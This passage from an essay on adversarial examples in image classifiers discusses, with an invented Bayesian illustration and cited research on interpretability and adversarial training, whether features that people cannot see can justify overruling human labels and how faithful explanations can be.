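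Suppose the picture also clearly shows a dog's body, and that this appearance is 1,000 times more likely in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. The faint pattern should not change anyone's mind, because the odds are still 50 to 1 for "dog". But a perturbation can add many patterns at once. Three independent patterns of the same strength multiply the odds of "cat" by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. The total evidence favours "cat" by 8 to 1, even though the picture looks like a dog.

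This calculation assumes that nobody has altered the photographs. Suppose someone adds all three patterns to one in every 1,000 dog photographs without changing the visible dog. In unaltered dog photographs, the three patterns occur together eight times in a million. More than 99% of the dog photographs that contain all three patterns would therefore be altered ones.

| Evidence in the picture | Nobody alters photographs | One dog photograph in 1,000 altered |
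|---|---|---|
| One faint pattern | 20 to 1 for "cat" | 19 to 1 for "cat" |
| Three faint patterns | 8,000 to 1 for "cat" | 63 to 1 for "cat" |
| Three faint patterns and a visible dog | 8 to 1 for "cat" | 16 to 1 for "dog" |

Such rare tampering hardly affects the value of a single pattern as evidence, but it reverses the conclusion from all the evidence combined. The three patterns were strong evidence because they rarely appear together by chance in photographs of dogs, and tampering is another possible reason for them to appear together. A network trained only on unaltered photographs has had no opportunity to learn that tampering can produce this combination.

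The numbers are invented, and patterns in real photographs are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, the example gives a reason to prefer robust features when someone may be trying to deceive the network, because a small perturbation cannot easily imitate them. In an archive nobody has tampered with, ignoring the faint patterns would discard good evidence.

### Labels from agreement and labels from tissue

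Whether a pattern people cannot see can justify overruling them depends on what makes a label correct. For some classes, people's agreement makes it correct. A face looks friendly if most viewers find it friendly, so a network whose label differs from all of theirs is wrong, whatever patterns it uses. Those patterns can at best help it predict what people will say. If a perturbation makes most people see the face as friendly, "friendly" becomes the correct label.

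ImageNet's labels came from votes, but its classes are mostly kinds of things, such as snakes and ships. When auditors corrected the label of the image labeled horned viper, they treated the vote as a measurement that could be wrong. A pattern people cannot see might in principle have revealed the same error.

A biopsy can show that a network classified a skin lesion correctly when every dermatologist got it wrong, even if the network relied on a pattern people cannot see. But adding a pattern typical of melanoma to a photograph of a harmless mole would not change the mole's cells, so a network that then classified it as melanoma would be wrong. The same pattern can therefore justify overruling dermatologists on an unaltered photograph but not on an altered one.

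### Whether explanations can be faithful and meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of a network's answer has to include any non-robust features the answer depends on, even though those features mean nothing to people. An explanation that mentioned only ears and a tail would make sense to people but leave out part of what the network used. They therefore criticise interpretability methods that build in assumptions about what a sensible explanation looks like, because these can hide features the network relies on.

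The weak step in the argument is the assumption that people cannot understand non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe these features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but being brittle does not make a feature incomprehensible. In the model with 10,000 faint pixels, the average brightness is non-robust and nobody can see the difference between the classes. The statement that images of one class are slightly brighter on average describes that difference completely, and people can understand it without seeing the difference. Researchers have also described part of the difference between men's and women's retinas by measuring it.

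Physicists have also connected what networks learn with quantities they already understood. Boge describes SciNet, a network that learned to predict a pendulum's motion from its past positions. One of its internal units closely tracked the damping constant and another tracked the spring constant, though nobody had given the network either concept. A third unit was hardly active.

Another group tested whether such a description was complete. They trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to distinguish the collisions. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, its accuracy fell to that level only after they also removed information about the different angles at which electrons and positrons scattered. If the network had been using anything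 else, it should have kept some of its accuracy.

These tests require somebody to think of the right quantity, so they are little help with features that nobody has a concept for. But people can acquire new concepts. Boge mentions the physicist Johannes Rydberg, whose formula described the spacing of the lines in light spectra. Rydberg did not have the concepts to explain the formula, but it later influenced Niels Bohr's model of the atom.

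A correlation may not reveal what a part of a network does. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes between two meanings of "representation". One concerns a relation between a representation and the thing it represents, and the other concerns the function of activity patterns in networks and brains. A unit that is active for most photographs of cats may help the network recognise cats, but its activity doesn't show that it stands for whiskers. Switching units off gives better evidence of their function. In a study that Boge describes, researchers switched off the units in an image-generating network that they had identified with trees, and fewer trees appeared in its pictures.

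A faithful explanation may also be too long to be very useful. Gorton and Lewis found that a perturbed image can activate hundreds of patterns inside a network, and someone could read the whole list without feeling that they understood the network's answer. A shorter explanation might be possible if superposition caused the mistake, because the features involved could be ordinary ones, such as spokes and whiskers, that the network stores in overlapping directions.

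The claim by Ilyas and colleagues is therefore too strong as a general rule, since nobody has shown that all non-robust features are impossible to describe. It may be true of some features, and it is a good reason to be wary of explanations that mention only what people can see.

### Training networks to ignore such features

The alternative is to change the network instead of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues say that making networks both robust and interpretable will require building human assumptions about features into their training. Adversarial training does this to some extent.

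This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as Bunzel's comparison showed. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues also made networks less accurate by filtering fine detail out of the images. Even after adversarial training, robust networks can still rely on patterns that mean nothing to people.

How much accuracy is worth giving up depends partly on the labels. ImageNet consists mostly of pictures in which people could see the class, so a network limited to visible evidence could in principle do very well. Some melanomas might show up in a photograph only as a pattern people cannot see, and a network trained to ignore that pattern would miss them.

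A hospital might prefer a more accurate network even if nobody understood all the features it used. Buckner points out that ease of understanding is only one quality of a good explanation, alongside others such as precision, factual accuracy, fit with existing theory and not depending too much on background conditions. A feature that nobody can understand may still have these other qualities. A hospital could test for some of them by comparing the network's answers with biopsy results from several clinics that use different cameras.
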